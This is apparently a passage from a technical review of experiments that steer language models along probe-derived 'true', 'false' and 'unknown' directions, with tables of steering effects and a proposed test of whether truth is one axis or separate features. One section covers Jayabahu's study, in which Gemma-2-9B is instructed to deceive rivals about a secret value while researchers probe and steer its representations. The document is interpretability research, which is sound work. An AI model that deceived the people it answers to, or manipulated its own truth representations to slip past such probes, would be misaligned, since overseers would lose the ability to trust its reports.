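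Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over true statements ($D_T$) or false ones ($D_F$), with a prime for the value after steering. The two effects are

$$\text{false to true: } \frac{D_F' - D_F}{D_T - D_F} \qquad \text{true to false: } \frac{D_T - D_T'}{D_T - D_F}.$$

An effect of 1 means that the steered statements get the same average answer as unsteered statements of the opposite kind.

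| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
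| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
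| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In steering experiments on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, making the model treat true statements as false worked better than the reverse in 19 of the 20 comparisons that used directions trained on true and false statements. In the 70B model, the average effect was 0.98 for true to false and 0.62 for false to true. This asymmetry may not mean that the model has a "false" feature that is easier to activate than its "true" feature.

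### Why unequal effects do not prove two features

A single axis can produce the same imbalance if the model is biased towards one answer. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" is $\sigma(s - 1)$, where $s$ is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and the −1 is a bias towards "FALSE". Without steering, the model answers "TRUE" with probability 0.73 for true statements and 0.05 for false ones. Steering either kind of statement halfway towards the other brings it to $s = 0$, where the probability is 0.27. The false-to-true effect is then (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.73 − 0.05), or about 0.32, and the true-to-false effect is about 0.68. Without the bias, both effects would be 0.5.

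Pushes along a logistic-regression direction may well fall short in this way. In the earlier example with Paris and Tokyo, the difference in means was (3, 0) and the tilted probe pointed along (1, 1). Adding (1.5, 1.5) to the average false statement gives it the same probe score as the average true one. But this moves the statement only half the distance along the truth axis, and equally far along the second coordinate, which describes the city.

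Saturation can also make the effects unequal. In the 70B model, all ten truth-trained directions had a true-to-false effect between 0.89 and 1.03, while their false-to-true effects ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. The true-to-false effects would cluster near 1 if the model already labelled ordinary false statements "FALSE" with near certainty, because no push could then raise the effect much above 1.

Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. In the 2023 version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark reported a true-to-false effect of 1.41 in LLaMA-13B, with the average answer moving from 77% "TRUE" to 92% "FALSE". If the two words shared all the probability, unsteered false statements must have received "FALSE" with a probability of about 72%, which is lower than for the steered true statements. One likely reason is that the researchers added the vector at each of seven layers,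 and these additions accumulate from layer to layer unless later layers cancel them.

The imbalance also depends on how researchers find the direction. For LLaMA-13B and the city statements, the logistic-regression direction had a false-to-true effect of 0.52 and a true-to-false effect of 0.24. The difference-in-means direction had the opposite imbalance, with effects of 0.72 and 1.28. A tendency to answer "FALSE" whenever something disturbs the activations cannot explain every result, because the difference-in-means direction for likely text, in the last row of the table, was better at turning false into true than the reverse in both LLaMA-2 models.

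### Steering before the answer appears

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut the statement off just before the word that determines whether it is true, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shift the activation of the last token along a probe's direction, once forwards and once backwards. They then measure how the log probability changes for the correct continuation, "Latvia", and for a random control of the same length. They use the control to detect directions that simply change the probability of every word.

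Suppose the forward push raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and that of the control by 0.2, and the backward push lowers them by 0.3 and 0.1. The effect specific to the correct word is

$$(0.5 + 0.3) - (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5.$$

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the absolute value of this figure and divide it by the variation their statistical model leaves unexplained. The table pools results from 16 models on three datasets, or 48 cases in all. A weak push corresponds to one standard deviation of each probe's scores, and a strong push to three.

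| Direction | Effect, weak push | Effect, strong push | Significant cases, strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Three-way SVM, "true" | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Both papers abbreviate their measure as NIE, but these figures use a different scale from Marks and Tegmark's. The figures aren't evidence for separate features over a single axis, because TTPD, which treats true and false as opposites, has almost as large an effect as sAwMIL, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

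The calculation also removes the information needed to compare the poles. A total of 0.8 could mean that pushing forwards raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.4 and pushing backwards lowers it by 0.4, or that pushing forwards raises it by 0.8 and pushing backwards does nothing. In both the main experiments and the appendix, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only along the "true" directions of the SVM and sAwMIL, never along a "false" or "neither" direction.

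The control is also weak because it uses a random word rather than a plausible wrong answer such as "Estonia", so a direction that raised the probability of every country would pass the test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves argue that nothing before "Latvia" is true or false. If so, steering there affects how the model chooses a continuation, not how it assesses a finished claim.

### The best probe is not the best lever

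The difference-in-means direction had the weakest effect in that test but usually the strongest in Marks and Tegmark's. The two experiments change different tokens and measure different outputs. Both also set the steering strength using each probe's own scores, so some directions may have had a larger effect because they disturbed the model more.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, control for this disturbance. They compare directions at strengths that cause the same average change in a model's next-word predictions on neutral text from Wikipedia. Their directions form a continuous family,

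$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction tilts to avoid that variation, as logistic regression does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and measured how much each push widened the gap between the true answer and the best false one. The direction that best detected truth had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. No direction in the family clearly steered towards truth better than the difference in means. This fits the example in which half of the push along the tilted direction goes into an irrelevant coordinate, and it agrees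 with Marks and Tegmark's ranking. A direction's accuracy as a "false" probe would therefore be a poor guide to whether steering along it changes the model's representation of falsehood. Sadeghi and Becker steered only towards the truthful end, so they could not compare the two poles.

They also steered towards "unknown", using the average difference between questions that the model never answered correctly and questions that it sometimes did. These were factual questions about entities of varying popularity. The table shows the percentage-point rise in abstentions on questions that the model had got wrong. An error counts as uncertain if the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer, and as confident if it usually did.

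| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to producing "neither" by steering, because the model gives up an answer without adopting the opposite one. But the model had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions in the "unknown" group, so the direction may represent a tendency to decline rather than a lack of evidence. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model's scores for "true" and "false" fell. A model with a single truth axis and a separate signal for doubt could behave the same way.

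### One push, opposite changes in accuracy

Jayabahu's experiments with secret values show how easily answer bias can look like a change in what a model represents as true. In a harder version of the task, the model has to work out whether the value is 0 or 1, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Jayabahu took a vector from a probe trained on conversations with allies and added it in every conversation with a rival, whatever the value was.

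In Qwen2.5-14B, switching from a negative to a positive push raised the share of truthful answers from 52.6% to 68.9% when the value was 1, but lowered it from 18.6% to 11.4% when the value was 0. The share moved in the same directions in Gemma-2-9B. Jayabahu concludes that the experiment can't show whether the push changed the model's representation of the value or just made it more inclined to answer "1".

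Any experiment that adds a vector and counts "TRUE" answers may have found only a direction that makes the word "TRUE" more likely. Such a direction would make false statements look true when added and true statements look false when subtracted. Marks and Tegmark reduce this risk by finding their directions with bare statements, without requesting a true-or-false answer, and by changing the activations over the statement instead of those at the point where the model answers.

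In another of Jayabahu's experiments, steering appeared to affect only one pole. Gemma-2-9B was given the value in its prompt and instructed to deceive rivals. When the value was 1, pushing along a direction trained on both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%. When the value was 0, the share stayed at zero for every push in either direction. A share of zero can't fall, and the pushes that should have raised it may have been too weak. The ally-trained direction influenced answers more strongly, and its largest negative push raised the share to 57 of 496 conversations.

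When the value was 1, the largest positive push along the first direction also reduced truthful answers from 52.4% to 43.1%. That push was 1.37 times as long as a typical activation, so Jayabahu attributes the decline to the general damage that large pushes cause. Someone who tested only this strength would have concluded that the direction had almost no effect.

### Changing more than one word or direction

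Schouten and colleagues avoided the problem of answer words by measuring a later activation. They moved a premise's activation along a truth direction and checked whether the activation of a sentence that the premise supports or rules out also moved along it. Their results suggest that the model uses a premise's position on this axis when it assesses what follows. But the intervention moved each premise along only one line, so it couldn't show whether the model also tracks support and contradiction separately.

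Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their truth vectors reliably flips models' outputs. They kept only statements for which the model followed all four instructions to support or refute, so a flip means the model departs from an instruction it would otherwise follow. Each of their vectors would raise one feature and lower the other in a single step, like the vector (1, −1) in the example with separate features.

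Yu and colleagues found cones of up to five directions in which every positive mixture flipped the answers. This shows that there are many ways to push an answer one way, but the two poles could still be exact opposites, because a cone that includes a direction $r$ usually doesn't include $-r$.

Even a model that reads truth along just one direction, $g$, could have such a cone. Suppose five mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $g$. Pushing the activation one unit along any of them moves it about 0.45 units along $g$. A positive mixture of length 1 has weights that sum to at least 1, so pushing one unit along it moves the activation at least as far along $g$. A strong enough push in any direction in the cone would therefore flip the answer.

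### Moving one pole alone

None of these studies moves one pole while holding the other fixed. The "true" and "false" directions that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found offer an obvious starting point, but adding the "false" direction $f$ would also change the score along the "true" direction $t$. If both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, a unit push along $f$ lowers the "true" score by 0.5. To keep that score fixed, an experimenter could use

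$$v = f - (f \cdot t)\,t = f + \tfrac{1}{2}t,$$

which raises the "false" score by 0.75 and leaves the "true" score unchanged.

A probe's score can stay fixed while the model's assessment changes. In the earlier example with three equally distant clusters, the first coordinate was truth and the second was how unfamiliar a name is. The directions were $t$ = (0.87, −0.5) and $f$ = (−0.87, −0.5), so $v$ is (−0.43, −0.75). Pushing along $v$ makes the statement less true and its names more familiar. These two changes cancel in the "true" score, so an experimenter would see the "false" score rise while the "true" score stayed the same, even though the model has only one truth axis.

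If deleting the "true" direction left a model unable to verify claims but still able to refute them, that would be evidence for separate features. Finding no such difference would show little unless the deletion had removed the feature. When Jayabahu deleted the direction for the secret value, the model behaved as before, but a new probe could still recover the value perfectly from what remained.

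A convincing test would need two interventions with different effects. Raising "false" should make the model refute familiar, well-supported claims while still being able to verify them, and lowering "true" should stop it verifying those claims without making it refute them. Steering along random directions with the same side effects on neutral text should do neither. The test would also need partial pushes along the truth axis for comparison, to show which combinations of answers a single score can produce.
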